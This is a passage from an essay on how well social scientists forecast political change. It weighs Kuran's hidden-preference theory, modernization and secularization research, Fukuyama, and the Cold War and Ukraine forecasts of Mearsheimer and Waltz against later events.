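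The French historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse predicted the Soviet Union's breakup but was wrong about the cause. Her *L'Empire éclaté* (1978) argued that high birth rates among Soviet Muslims would strain the union until it broke. But in the March 1991 referendum, more than 90% of voters in the Central Asian republics chose to keep the union, and the Baltic states, where birth rates were low, led the move to secede.

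People had predicted the end of Bolshevik rule since 1917, and the failed predictions have largely been forgotten. With so many forecasts, some were bound to come close. The successes of Amalrik, Todd and Collins are therefore weaker evidence for their methods than they seem when listed together.

### Kuran on hidden preferences

Timur Kuran, an economist then at the University of Southern California, argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that revolutions would surprise people even with better economic data, because those who hate a repressive regime pretend to support it. Each has a threshold, the share of the population that must protest openly before they join, and nobody can see anyone else's threshold.

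In Kuran's example, ten people each join a protest once a certain share of the population is protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests alone, which makes 10%, and no one else joins because the next threshold is 20%. If some private grievance lowers the second person's threshold to 10%, she joins, and the protest grows one person at a time until nine of the ten are in the street. A slight change in one person's threshold is therefore the only difference between a stable dictatorship and a revolution. An observer who knew the average level of discontent almost exactly could not have told the two societies apart.

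Kuran also explained why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once the regime has fallen, even its sincere supporters have reasons to say they always opposed it, so historians find evidence of discontent everywhere. But in a survey of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, only 5% said they had expected such a revolution a year earlier, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

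The theory fits East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where crowds grew within weeks from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. It fits the Soviet Union less well, because the leadership began the change there and the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus signed the agreement that ended the state. Still, something like a cascade took place among voters. In March 1991 about 70% of Ukrainian voters supported a renewed union, and in December about 90% voted for independence. The questions differed and the failed coup came between the two votes, so some voters had probably changed their minds rather than revealed a view they already held.

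Kuran's theory is hard to refute because people's thresholds for joining a revolt are almost impossible to measure before a revolution, though easy to infer afterward. It does predict that revolutions will keep surprising people, including those who lead them. Collins objected that he had used his own theory to predict the Soviet break-up without knowing what anyone privately thought. The two theories are compatible if long-run pressures determine which regimes are fragile and hidden preferences determine when they fall. A forecaster could then have said in 1980 that the Soviet empire was in danger, but could not have known that it would collapse in 1991.

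## Modernization, secularization and the end of history

Most people who foresaw the Soviet collapse thought the state was failing. Modernization theory instead suggested that change would come because Soviet development had partly succeeded. By the 1980s most Soviet citizens lived in cities and had some secondary schooling, and the theory implies that such people will eventually want a say in how they are governed.

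Modernization theory is the claim that economic development changes what people want and how they organise, so that societies become more alike as they grow richer. Industry draws peasants into towns, where they can compare grievances, form unions and strike. Employers need workers who can read, so schools spread, and literate people follow politics and feel more able to take part. A growing middle class wants to protect its property from the ruler. Social scientists forecast from these changes that developing countries would become democracies. They also expected development to weaken religion, because state schools and hospitals take over work that churches used to do, science explains more, and people who move to towns live far from their village priest. Marx had also expected industry to lead every society to the same outcome, but he thought it would be communism.

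### Lipset's claim about wealth and democracy

The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset made the best-known version of the political forecast in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959). He compared countries in Europe, the English-speaking world and Latin America, and found that the democracies were on average richer, more industrial, more urban and better educated. He concluded that the richer a nation is, the more likely it is to "sustain democracy".

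The word "sustain" suggests that wealth protects democracies that already exist. Elsewhere in the article Lipset wrote that wealth was causally related to "the development of democracy", which suggests that it also creates them. One of his reasons was that the upper classes in a rich country can lose some income to redistribution without much hardship, so they have less reason to resist a new democracy or overthrow an existing one. He claimed that wealth improves the chances of democracy, so a single exception such as India, a poor country that held free elections for decades, does not refute him.

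Nobody disputes that richer countries are more likely to be democracies. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, reports that in 1999, 94% of countries with incomes above $10,000 a head held free and competitive elections, compared with 18% of those below $2,000. This correlation could arise because development turns dictatorships into democracies, because it keeps existing democracies from collapsing, or because something in a country's past made it both rich and democratic. Economists and political scientists have spent three decades trying to distinguish between these explanations.

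### Wealth as protection

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, classified the governments of 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 as democracies or dictatorships and counted how often each type changed to the other. The table shows the share of each type that changed in an average year, by income per head in 1985 dollars.

| Income per head | Dictatorships that became democracies | Democracies that became dictatorships |
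|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Over $7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

Democracies became steadily less likely to collapse as incomes rose. The richest one to fall was Argentina in 1975, with an income of $6,055 per person. The 32 democracies above that level lasted a combined 736 years without a collapse, while 39 of the 69 poorer ones fell.

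This protection alone can produce Lipset's correlation. Suppose there are 100 rich and 100 poor dictatorships, and each year 2% of the remaining dictatorships in each group become democracies for reasons unrelated to income. Rich democracies never fall, but 10% of poor ones do each year. After fifty years, about 64 of the rich countries are democracies but only about 17 of the poor ones, although wealth has not created any of them.

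Przeworski and Limongi also argued that people can easily attribute a transition to development when chance would explain it. Taiwan had an income of $968 in 1961, grew rapidly, and held its first contested presidential election in the mid-1990s. But a dictatorship with a 2% chance each year of falling for reasons unrelated to development has about a 50% chance of falling within 34 years, even if the country stays poor. Only 19 of 123 dictatorships met the theory's condition by developing over a long period and reaching $4,115, the income at which a country was as likely as not to be a democracy. Singapore passed that level in 1972 and was still a dictatorship in 1990, when its income was $11,698.

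Przeworski and Limongi concluded that there were no grounds for believing that development breeds democracies, but their figures are less clear-cut. At per capita incomes between $4,000 and $7,000, 13 dictatorships fell in 232 country-years, a rate of 5.6% a year, compared with 1.7% below $4,000. The rate drops above $7,000, but that figure comes from one transition in 30 country-years. The results show convincingly that rich democracies rarely collapsed between 1950 and 1990, but they only weakly support the claim that development does nothing to bring dictatorships down.

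Lipset wrongly thought that rapid industrialisation endangered democracy by breeding extremist movements. Przeworski and Limongi found that about 5% of democracies fell in the year after incomes declined, compared with 1.6% in the year after incomes rose.

### Comparing each country with itself

Norway is richer and more democratic than Nigeria, but this comparison cannot show whether Norway's wealth made it democratic or whether its history made it both. Researchers can instead ask whether each country became more democratic as it became richer. This removes the influence of anything that never changes within a country, such as its geography or colonial past. Statisticians call this controlling for fixed effects.

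*Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the method with the democracies that existed between 1955 and 1990. Those with incomes below the world average had more coups than those above it. But countries had no more coups in years when their income was below their own average than in years when it was above. In the full analysis, income had no significant effect on transitions to or from democracy, either between 1960 and 2000 or in a smaller set of countries going back to 1875.

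If this is right, wealth doesn't protect democracies either, and Przeworski and Limongi were measuring the effect of an older cause. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that in former colonies this cause was how Europeans ruled. Where disease killed settlers, or a large population could be exploited, colonisers built coercive institutions that enriched a few. Where many Europeans settled, they demanded secure property and limits on their rulers. Both kinds of institutions tended to persist, and those in the settler colonies later led to prosperity and democracy.

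The method discards every difference between countries, which is most of the evidence. Norway, for example, was a democracy throughout the post-war period and could hardly become more democratic, however fast it grew. Forty years of data may also miss the effect if development takes two generations to change a country's politics. Finding no effect is strong evidence against one only if the test would probably have detected it.

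The colonial explanation is also incomplete. Treisman (2020) calculates in *Economic Development and Democracy* that colonial history and the origin of a country's legal system together account for less than a fifth of the variation in political regimes today. He notes that Panama and Indonesia had been democracies for decades, even though many settlers died there. Indonesia is now a weaker example, because the latest international ratings place it just below the threshold for democracy.

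### Effects that depend on circumstances

Boix used data going back to 1820, when there were almost no democracies, and still controlled for fixed differences between countries. He estimates that doubling a country's income eventually raises its democracy score by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. He argues that Acemoglu and co-authors probably missed this because their long-run data covered only about 25 countries, observed every 25 years. He also found that past income helps predict later democracy, but not the reverse.

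Another of his findings does not fit well with the view that early institutions produced wealth and democracy together. Countries that were rich in 1850 were mostly still rich in 2000, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation for democracy between those years was only 0.17. If institutions from before 1800 led directly to democracy, the countries that had them should already have been more democratic in 1850, but hardly any country was democratic then.

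Boix found that income had a weaker effect on democracy after 1945, which helps to explain why researchers who used only post-war data found little effect. He attributes this partly to the great powers. During the Cold War the United States often supported dictators in poor allied countries because it feared that elections would lead to revolution. It backed democracy more readily in richer allies such as South Korea, and in most places after the Soviet Union collapsed. Income also matters less in countries that are already rich and democratic, since they have little room to become more democratic.

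Treisman found that the link between income and democracy depends on the length of time considered. A country's income does little to predict whether it will change regime in the next year. He estimates that over twenty years, however, a dictatorship with an income of $10,000 per person is 69 percentage points more likely to adopt competitive elections than one with $1,000. The margin of error is roughly 40 points either way, but the effect appears under five different definitions of democracy.

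His explanation is that development makes a country ready for democracy, but some other event sets off the change. The event is usually the loss of a leader, through death, defeat in war or an economic crisis that forces him out. In a poor dictatorship another dictator takes over, but in a richer one opponents are better organised and a new regime is more likely. Income per head tripled in Indonesia under Suharto, who looked secure in 1996. Two years later, after a financial crisis, street protests forced him to resign and the country became a democracy. Economic growth therefore keeps a dictator popular while he rules, but the higher incomes it brings weaken the regime when he goes.

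None of these designs can exclude a cause that changes slowly over time, such as the spread of democratic ideas between neighbouring countries. A theory in which change depends on a trigger is also harder to use for forecasting. Treisman argues that both democracy and dictatorship can last at middle incomes, and that which one a country has depends on whether people expect others to join them in opposing the government, much as in Kuran's account of 1989. Argentina, for example, switched between the two repeatedly from 1912 to 1983. The theory does not predict when any one country will become a democracy, but it implies that more of the middle-income dictatorships than of the poor ones will do so over the next twenty years.

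### What Fukuyama claimed

In the summer of 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama published an essay that many people still cite as a failed forecast. *Have we reached the end of history?* (Fukuyama, 1989), the RAND edition of the essay, claims that the world may have reached "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. Fukuyama took this use of "history" from the German philosopher Hegel, for whom it meant a contest between ideas about how people should live. Fascism had lost that contest in 1945, and communism was now losing it.

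Fukuyama wrote that liberalism had won mainly in the realm of ideas, that its victory in the material world was incomplete, and that journals would still have plenty of events to report. He did not predict an end to wars, coups or crises, so terrorist attacks and invasions do not refute his thesis. A rival system would refute the thesis if its supporters claimed it suited all countries and other countries chose to copy it.

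Fukuyama's 1992 book, *The End of History and the Last Man*, added a mechanism. It argued that modern science gives an advantage to countries that industrialize, so all countries must adopt similar economies, and that richer and better-educated people then demand recognition as equals, which only democracy gives them. The first half of this argument is modernization theory, and Fukuyama relied on the same correlation as Lipset.

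### China

China is the largest test of both Fukuyama's and Lipset's theories. Its output per head has grown more than tenfold since 1989, and the Communist Party still governs alone. In 1996 Henry Rowen, a Stanford economist, predicted that China would be a democracy by around 2015, because its income would by then match that of other countries that had become democracies. In 2007 he revised this, predicting that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, would class China as "partly free" by 2015 and "free" by 2025. Freedom House has rated it "not free" every year.

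Rowen was right about growth but wrong about its political effect. Treisman defends the theory by arguing that China is not yet rich enough to be an exception. He found that every country with an income above about $25,000 a head was a democracy, a dictatorship with enormous oil revenues, or Singapore. China was below $15,000 in 2016, a level at which dictatorships are still common. He does not count the Gulf oil states against the theory, because they grew rich without the industry, education and female employment that are supposed to bring about democracy.

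This defence was reasonable in 2020, but it may not hold much longer. Chinese output per head has grown by more than half since 2016 and is now close to $25,000. Singapore is the only country without oil that is an exception above that level. If China passes that level under one-party rule, the exceptions will include a sixth of the world's population.

It is less clear whether China offers a rival ideal. Fukuyama wrote in 2014 that its mixture of authoritarian government and a partly market economy was the only serious competitor to liberal democracy. He still expected that in fifty years China would have become more like America and Europe, rather than the reverse. Chinese leaders have described their system as an option for other developing countries, but few governments have tried to build a ruling party like China's, though many more have bought Chinese surveillance equipment.

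### Counting democracies

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries on hundreds of features of their politics. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) use these ratings to count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Several countries are close to the line between the two, so the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. The number of democracies was 36 in 1975 and peaked at 95 in 2016. Liberal democracies, which also have independent courts and legislatures that restrain the government, fell from 45 in 2009 to 31. The United States dropped out of that group in 2025, though it still counts as a democracy.

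The share of people living in democracies fell much further, from 50% in 2005 to 26% in 2025. India, which V-Dem now classes as an autocracy that holds elections, accounts for about 18 of those 24 points, so the figure depends heavily on one disputed judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of a global decline in the decade before their study when they used measures that need less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections. They argue that the experts who rate countries may have become gloomier.

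By V-Dem's figures, a forecast made in 1989 that democracy would keep spreading was right for about two decades and has been wrong since. Fukuyama's narrower claim about ideals has done better. Of the 92 autocracies, 57 still hold multiparty elections, which suggests that their rulers need at least the appearance of popular consent. But the number without such elections rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. Fukuyama also thought that ideas would shape the material world in the long run, but he gave no date, so a few bad decades cannot refute that claim.

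The recent decline is a bigger problem for Przeworski and Limongi's safest finding, that no democracy had ever fallen above a certain income. They put Hungary's income at $5,650 in 1987. It has since roughly doubled and is now far above their threshold, but V-Dem classed Hungary as an autocracy in 2025. Przeworski and Limongi dated the end of a democracy by the coup that overthrew it, while Hungary's government weakened the courts and the press and kept holding elections. Wealth may still prevent coups, but it seems to give less protection against an elected government that gradually disables its opponents.

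### Berger's forecast and reversal

The forecast that religion would decline is much older than Lipset's. According to the American sociologist Rodney Stark, the English writer Thomas Woolston predicted around 1710 that Christianity would be gone by 1900. By the 1960s most sociologists of religion accepted the secularization thesis, the claim that religion loses influence as societies modernize.

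In *The Sacred Canopy* (1967), the Austrian-born American sociologist Peter Berger gave one of the most careful explanations of why modernization would weaken religion. He argued that where everyone belongs to the same church, its teachings seem obvious. In a modern city, people meet neighbours who believe other things, or nothing, so their own faith becomes one option among several and is harder to take for granted. In 1968 Berger told *The New York Times* that by the twenty-first century believers would probably survive only in small sects, "huddled together to resist a worldwide secular culture".

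This forecast had a date and a clear outcome, and it failed. At least three-quarters of the world's people had a religion in 2000. Berger admitted the error in *The Desecularization of the World* (1999), writing that the world was "as furiously religious as it ever was". He pointed to the Islamic revival and the spread of Pentecostal Protestantism in Latin America and Africa. He made two exceptions, Western Europe and an international class of people with Western-style university degrees. In the article "Secularization, R.I.P.", published the same year, Stark argued that competition between churches makes people more religious, as he thought it had in the United States.

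Berger's original reasoning had some support in Western Europe, but he wrongly assumed that the rest of the world would follow within a generation. A 1968 forecast of no change in the religious share of the world's population would have been far more accurate.

The evidence of the time supported his change of mind. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, using surveys of 49 countries, found that 33 of them became more religious between 1981 and 2007. But between about 2007 and 2019, 43 of the 49 became less religious, and the United States was among those where religion declined fastest.

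### Religious decline in three stages

In August 2025 Jörg Stolz and colleagues published a more precise version of the secularization thesis in *Nature Communications*, based on surveys of 111 countries and territories. They compared younger and older adults within each country on how often they attend worship, how important religion is to them, and whether they identify with one. The gap between young and old typically appears first in attendance, then in the importance of religion, and finally in religious identity. A plausible reason is that people have to give up time every week to attend but can keep a label without any effort.

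In their account, many African countries are in the first stage, the United States and much of Latin America and Asia are in the second, and much of Europe is in the last. The pattern does not fit several formerly communist countries, where religion recovered after 1990, or Israel, where young people are at least as religious as their elders. Most of the countries in the later stages have Christian or Buddhist traditions, so there is little evidence yet on whether Muslim and Hindu societies will go through all three.

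Stolz and colleagues infer a sequence over time largely by comparing countries that are at different stages today. In 1973, the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell called the same inference a fallacy when other researchers used it to link development with democracy. Repeated surveys in Europe and the United States suggest that growing more devout with age is not the main reason older people are more religious, since each generation has mostly stayed less religious than the one before it.

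The Pew Research Center estimated in 2025 that the share of the world's population with a religion fell only slightly, from 76.7% in 2010 to 75.8% in 2020. The Christian share fell by 1.8 percentage points to 28.8%, the Muslim share rose by 1.8 points to 25.6%, and the share with no religion rose by about one point to 24.2%.

These figures are compatible with rapid secularization in many countries, because religious populations grow faster. Suppose two countries have 100 people each. In the first, the number of believers falls from 60 to 50 and the population does not grow. In the second, 95% remain believers while the population grows to 150. The first country has secularized quickly, but the share of believers across both countries has fallen only from 77.5% to 77%. Pew projected in 2015 that differences in birth rates would reduce the share of people without a religion by 2050. But that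 share has risen slightly so far, because so many Christians have left their churches.

The decline has paused in the United States. The Christian share of adults fell from 78% in 2007 to 62% in Pew's large 2023–24 survey, but it had stayed between 60% and 64% since about 2019. The pause is weak evidence against the thesis because only 46% of the youngest adults are Christian, compared with 80% of the oldest. The overall share will fall as older people die unless today's young people become much more religious or the next generation is more devout than they are. A pause that lasted another twenty years would be hard to reconcile with the three stages.

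### Are these still the original theses?

Observers in 1999 were right that Berger's forecast had failed, but Stark was wrong to reject the underlying theory. Thirty years was long enough to test a claim about the year 2000 but too short to test a process that works by one generation replacing another. Like Hansen's theory of stagnation, secularization theory seemed refuted for decades and then recovered when the trends changed. Berger's forecast was still wrong, and it would have badly misled anyone who had planned in 1968 for a world of small sects.

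The version of the thesis that recovered is also weaker. Stolz and colleagues kept the idea that religion tends to decline as countries develop, but dropped the date, the claim that the whole world would become secular together, and the prediction that only sects would remain. Berger never returned to his old view. In *The Many Altars of Modernity* (2014), he argued that modern life leads people to live alongside many faiths and secular ways of thinking, without necessarily giving up their own. Although the new thesis is narrower, it adds a prediction about the order in which different kinds of religious commitment fade, and Lakatos would have counted this as a healthy revision. The thesis would be wrong if young people in the countries now at the first stage kept attending worship but began to drop their religious identity, or if their children returned to regular worship.

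The revised theory of democracy has moved further from the original. Treisman says that his version certainly differs from Lipset's, and that some may see it as an alternative rather than an adaptation. Lipset's claim that richer countries have a better chance of democracy survives, but it now applies only to countries that did not get rich from oil, and only after a long enough wait and the loss of a leader. Some evidence supports each condition, but researchers added them after seeing which countries had failed to democratise, so past data cannot fully test them.

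A future change of leader in Beijing would be a better test of Treisman's theory. China replaced its top leader in 2002 and 2012 without moving towards democracy, but it was much poorer then, and the theory gave little reason to expect democratization. A smooth handover when China's income per person is $25,000 would count against the theory, although it would be only one case.

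## International relations theories after the Cold War

Structural realism was the most influential theory of international relations when the Cold War ended. Unlike modernization theory, which uses changes inside a country to forecast how it will be governed, it almost entirely ignores countries' internal characteristics. Its leading author, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, argued that states in similar positions behave similarly whether they are democracies or dictatorships. A structural realist can therefore forecast from little more than the number and strength of the great powers.

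### How structural realism produces a forecast

In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) starts from anarchy, which in international relations means only that no authority stands above states. If one state attacks another, nobody is obliged to help the victim, and a state that trusts the wrong neighbour may not survive. Each state therefore tries to be strong compared with the others and looks for chances to weaken its rivals. It will be tempted to attack when it thinks it is likely to win without heavy losses.

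How often great powers go to war depends on how power is distributed among them. Two great powers form only one pair that could fight, while five form ten. With five, two or three states can also join forces against another, and governments can misjudge who will join which side. Mearsheimer attributed the peace in Europe after 1945 to there being only two great powers, their rough equality and their nuclear weapons.

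He conceded that no study had shown conclusively that two great powers are safer than several, and that his case rested "chiefly on deduction". Europe had always had several great powers before 1945, and its only period with two was also its only period with nuclear weapons, so nobody could separate the effect of having two powers from the effect of the weapons. Athens had fought Sparta, and Rome had fought Carthage, in what look like two-power systems.

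### Gaddis's charge

In 1992 the historian John Lewis Gaddis argued that no major theory of international relations had come close to forecasting the end of the Cold War, although the field had promised scientific prediction for decades. Gaddis was also criticising himself. Mearsheimer had borrowed the phrase "the long peace" from him, and Stephanson points out in *Simplicissimus* that Gaddis had celebrated the Cold War's stability just as it was ending.

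Realists replied that their theory describes pressures on states, so a single event cannot refute it. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), wrote that "structures shape and shove" but do not determine what states do. This is a fair defence, but it implies that no one could have used the theory to forecast the end of the Cold War. Randall Collins's equally general theory of empires, however, did point to the Soviet break-up. Some realists later explained the Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe as the natural response of a declining power, but few had forecast it on those grounds.

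Cox (2009), in *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong*, blames specialists in Soviet affairs, most of whom thought the system would endure despite its problems. He is probably right about the main source of the error, but structural realists had little reason to consult those specialists, because structural realism treats a state's internal politics as secondary.

### Mearsheimer's forecasts for Europe

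*Back to the Future* is unusually easy to score because Mearsheimer stated his condition at the start and said that events would test his theory. His forecast assumed a complete end to the Cold War, in which Soviet troops left Eastern Europe, American and British troops left Germany, and NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact stopped functioning as alliances.

| Condition or forecast in 1990 | What happened |
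|---|---|
| Soviet troops leave Eastern Europe | They left by 1994 |
| American and British troops leave, and both alliances stop functioning | The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, but smaller American and British forces stayed and NATO grew from 16 members to 32 |
| A united Germany will not accept NATO for very long | Germany is still a member |
| Nuclear weapons will probably spread in Europe, with Germany a likely owner | No new European state has kept or built them, and Germany renounced them again by treaty in 1990 |
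| Hungary and Romania may go to war over Transylvania | They signed a treaty in 1996, and both joined NATO and the European Union |
| Europe will be more prone to war than in 1945–90 | Wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine killed far more people than any European war of those years |

The forecast of a nuclear Germany went untested because American protection continued. Mearsheimer had said in a footnote that a partial American withdrawal was also quite likely, so he was not committed to the scenario he analysed. But he did claim that Germany would reject NATO, which he gave as a reason to expect the alliance to fade, and that claim was wrong. His reasoning about nuclear weapons has some indirect support. In February 2025, when Germans had begun to doubt American protection, Friedrich Merz, who was about to become chancellor, proposed talks with France and Britain about sharing their nuclear weapons.

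Mearsheimer's forecast of a more violent Europe came true even though its condition did not hold. He counted at most 15,000 deaths in European wars between 1945 and 1990, whereas the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s killed around 140,000 people and the war in Ukraine has killed more. He had expected the danger to come mainly from several great powers competing in the middle of the continent, but the Yugoslav wars grew out of the collapse of one state, and no great powers fought each other over it.

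The location of the wars fits his theory better, since almost all of the fighting took place outside NATO, in countries without an American security guarantee. However, most NATO members were also democracies and belonged to the European Union or hoped to join. Liberal theories therefore predict the same pattern, and the European record cannot show which cause mattered most.

### NATO and the next great powers

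Waltz made a similar forecast without Mearsheimer's condition. He expected NATO to dwindle and eventually disappear once the Soviet threat was gone. In his 1993 article *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, he also expected other states to balance American power, and named Japan, China, and Germany or a West European state as the likely new great powers. He thought the United States would remain the strongest country for some years.

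In 2000 Waltz admitted his mistake about NATO, but claimed he had been right in a basic sense because the alliance no longer had an enemy to protect its members from. He blamed the error on "an underestimation of America's folly". In his view, the United States kept NATO alive to control European foreign policy, and the strongest state can ignore structural pressures with little to fear in the short run. This account is plausible, but if the strongest state can ignore those pressures, the theory is a poor guide to its behavior, even though its choices matter most.

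Waltz wrote that realist theory is better at predicting what will happen than when. His forecast about China has done very well. He thought its economy could keep growing at 7% to 9% a year for another decade or more, and it grew by about 10% a year over the next ten. His forecast about Japan has done worse. He called a rich country's choice not to become a great power a "structural anomaly" that would be hard to sustain. Japan still has no nuclear weapons, although its government decided in 2022 to raise defence spending sharply.

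His warnings about NATO's expansion have proved more accurate than his forecast that the alliance would end. He said admitting new members would strengthen hardliners in Russia and push the country towards China, and both happened. He also thought mounting troubles might halt the expansion, but sixteen countries have joined since 1999.

In *Evaluating IR's Crystal Balls* (2003), Christopher Fettweis checked predictions that scholars made soon after the fall of the Berlin Wall against the events of the following fourteen years. He compared structural realists with constructivists, who hold that ideas and norms shape how states behave. The constructivists better predicted whether other states would balance against America, whether several great powers would emerge, and how much conflict there would be.

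Two things weaken this result. Constructivists mostly expected the habits of cooperation among rich democracies to last, so a forecaster with no theory who predicted no change would have made many of the same forecasts. The review also ended before China became the world's second-largest economy and before Russia and China drew close. A new review would probably score the realists higher on balancing and the rise of new powers, but not on NATO or Germany.

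### Nuclear weapons and war in Ukraine

The breakup of the Soviet Union left almost 4,000 nuclear weapons on Ukrainian territory, 1,656 of them long-range. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, Mearsheimer (1993) argued that Ukraine should keep the long-range weapons because nothing else could deter Russia. He also forecast that it would keep them, reasoning that an insecure state does not hand its best weapons to the neighbour it fears most. He called a Ukrainian deterrent inevitable, whatever the West did.

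Mearsheimer's forecast that Ukraine would keep its nuclear weapons was unconditional, and it failed within a year. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons in return for compensation and security assurances from the United States and Russia, and the last warheads left in 1996. As Mearsheimer had acknowledged, Ukraine could not launch most of them without Moscow. It also badly needed Western money and recognition. Sinovets and Budjeryn, who studied Ukrainian and American archives, found that Ukrainian leaders claimed the weapons as rightful property, while Americans trained in deterrence theory assumed they wanted a deterrent, an assumption Mearsheimer seems to have shared.

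Mearsheimer was much more accurate about the danger of war. He warned that relations between Russia and Ukraine were likely to deteriorate, and his reasons included control of Crimea, the large Russian minority and Russian doubts about Ukrainian independence. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the economist Tyler Cowen called the 1993 article prescient in a Marginal Revolution post, *John Mearsheimer on Ukraine and nuclear weapons, in 1993* (2014). Mearsheimer had given no date or probability, but few other scholars expected Russia to intervene, even in 2014. In the last week of that February, researchers at the College of William & Mary asked about 900 scholars of international relations whether Russian forces would intervene in Ukraine's crisis. Only 14% said yes and 57% said no, in the same week that Russian soldiers took over Crimea's parliament.

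In *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault*, Mearsheimer (2014) argued that Western efforts to bring Ukraine into NATO and the European Union had provoked Russia, and warned that continuing them would bring disaster for Ukraine. But he also thought President Vladimir Putin would understand that conquering Ukraine would be like swallowing a porcupine, and in a 2015 lecture he said Putin was too smart to try. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022 and sent columns towards Kyiv.

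Specter (2022), in *Realism after Ukraine*, disputes the claim by Mearsheimer's admirers that Russia's invasion of Ukraine proved him right. He argues that Mearsheimer treats Putin's decision as the mechanical result of NATO expansion, when it also depended on Russian ideas about identity, status and the country's rightful sphere of influence, and Putin could have chosen otherwise. He adds that realists drew opposite lessons from the war, since some wanted a settlement with territorial concessions and others thought Putin would negotiate only after heavier losses.

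Mearsheimer deserves credit for seeing early that Ukraine was in danger, but his explanation changed. In 1993 he named a long open border, nationalism and mixed populations as the main causes, and mentioned NATO only as a bad remedy that was "sure to enrage" Russia. By 2014 he considered NATO enlargement the root of the problem. The two accounts are compatible, but if the border alone made conflict likely, keeping Ukraine out of NATO might not have prevented it. Finland, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, gives some evidence on this point, since it joined NATO in 2023 and Russia did not attack. A realist can answer that Ukraine matters far more to Moscow, but much of the reason is history and identity, which structural realism leaves out.

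The war also contradicted Mearsheimer's 1993 judgement that Ukraine could not build an army able to stop a Russian attack. Three years after the invasion, Ukraine still held about four-fifths of its territory. In 1994 the MIT political scientist Barry Posen made a better forecast, based on a detailed study of terrain and forces. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Barry Posen's 1994 defense concept for Ukraine*, he thought Ukraine could delay an invader in the east and defend the west while inflicting heavy losses on the attacker, provided it received fuel, weapons and ammunition from abroad. The best forecasts of the invasion's date came from American and British intelligence, which watched Russian troops gather and said publicly that an invasion was near.

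### Liberal forecasts and the democratic peace

Liberal theorists expected Europe to stay peaceful because trade makes war expensive, because shared institutions help governments cooperate, or because democracies do not fight each other. Some thought the European Community would take in Eastern Europe, and it did. A few expected it to become a single state, which has not happened.

The forecast that trade would prevent war has the weakest record. Mearsheimer objected in 1990 that a state will put its survival ahead of its prosperity when the two conflict, and Waltz noted that close economic ties had not prevented the First World War. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, a trade valuable to both sides, but it still invaded Ukraine in 2022.

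Democratic peace theory has done much better. It holds that democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other, though they often fight other states. The political scientist Jack Levy called this the closest thing to an empirical law in the study of international relations. The usual explanations are that voters bear the consequences of war, or that democracies expect each other to compromise.

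Waltz made three objections to democratic peace theory. First, democracies have sometimes avoided war with each other for reasons other than democracy. Britain and France came close to fighting over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, but both had Germany to worry about. Second, the definition of democracy can shift. Some American scholars admired Germany's constitution before 1914, but Americans later decided that Germany had not been a real democracy. Third, the United States helped to undermine an elected government in Chile and sent troops to the Dominican Republic. It could do so without a full war because both countries were weak.

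Another objection is that the pattern could be chance. If 5 of the world's 50 states were democracies, only 10 of the 1,225 possible pairs of states would be democratic pairs. If 50 pairs went to war at random, the expected number of democratic pairs among them would be 0.4, so finding none would prove little. David Spiro made a similar argument in 1994. It has become less convincing since, because democratic pairs now make up about a quarter of all pairs and still almost never go to war. The nearest exception is the 1999 war between India and Pakistan in the Kargil district of Kashmir, when both countries had elected governments.

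Democratic peace theory supports a good conditional forecast that two countries will not fight if both remain democracies. Forecasting peace in a region also requires knowing whether its democracies will last, which the theory does not predict. The theory did not help forecast the war in Ukraine, since Russia was not a democracy.

### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, of New York University, built a narrower model that forecasts how a particular political dispute will end. It uses information about the people involved that structural realism ignores.

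Suppose a government is deciding how much to raise the price of fuel, on a scale from 0 (no rise) to 100 (the largest rise anyone wants). Experts on the country list everyone who will try to influence the decision and estimate what each wants, how much power each has, and how much each cares about this issue compared with other issues. Each player's weight is their power multiplied by their concern.

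| Player | Position | Power | Concern | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | 0 | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Army | 20 | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| President | 60 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Finance ministry | 100 | 80 | 50% | 40 |

The total weight is 121. Counting up from 0, the cumulative weight reaches half of that at the president's position, so the model's first forecast is 60. This is the weighted median, which would beat any other position head-to-head if each player backed the nearer option. If a banking crisis distracts the finance ministry and its concern drops to 20%, the median falls to 20, even though no player's position has changed.

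The model then simulates bargaining. For each pair of players, it estimates what each expects to gain by pressing the other to move, given who would support them and how much risk they will accept. Players make demands on each other, and those who expect to lose a confrontation accept the offer that requires the smallest move. The model recalculates the median from the new positions and repeats the process until nobody expects to gain by continuing.

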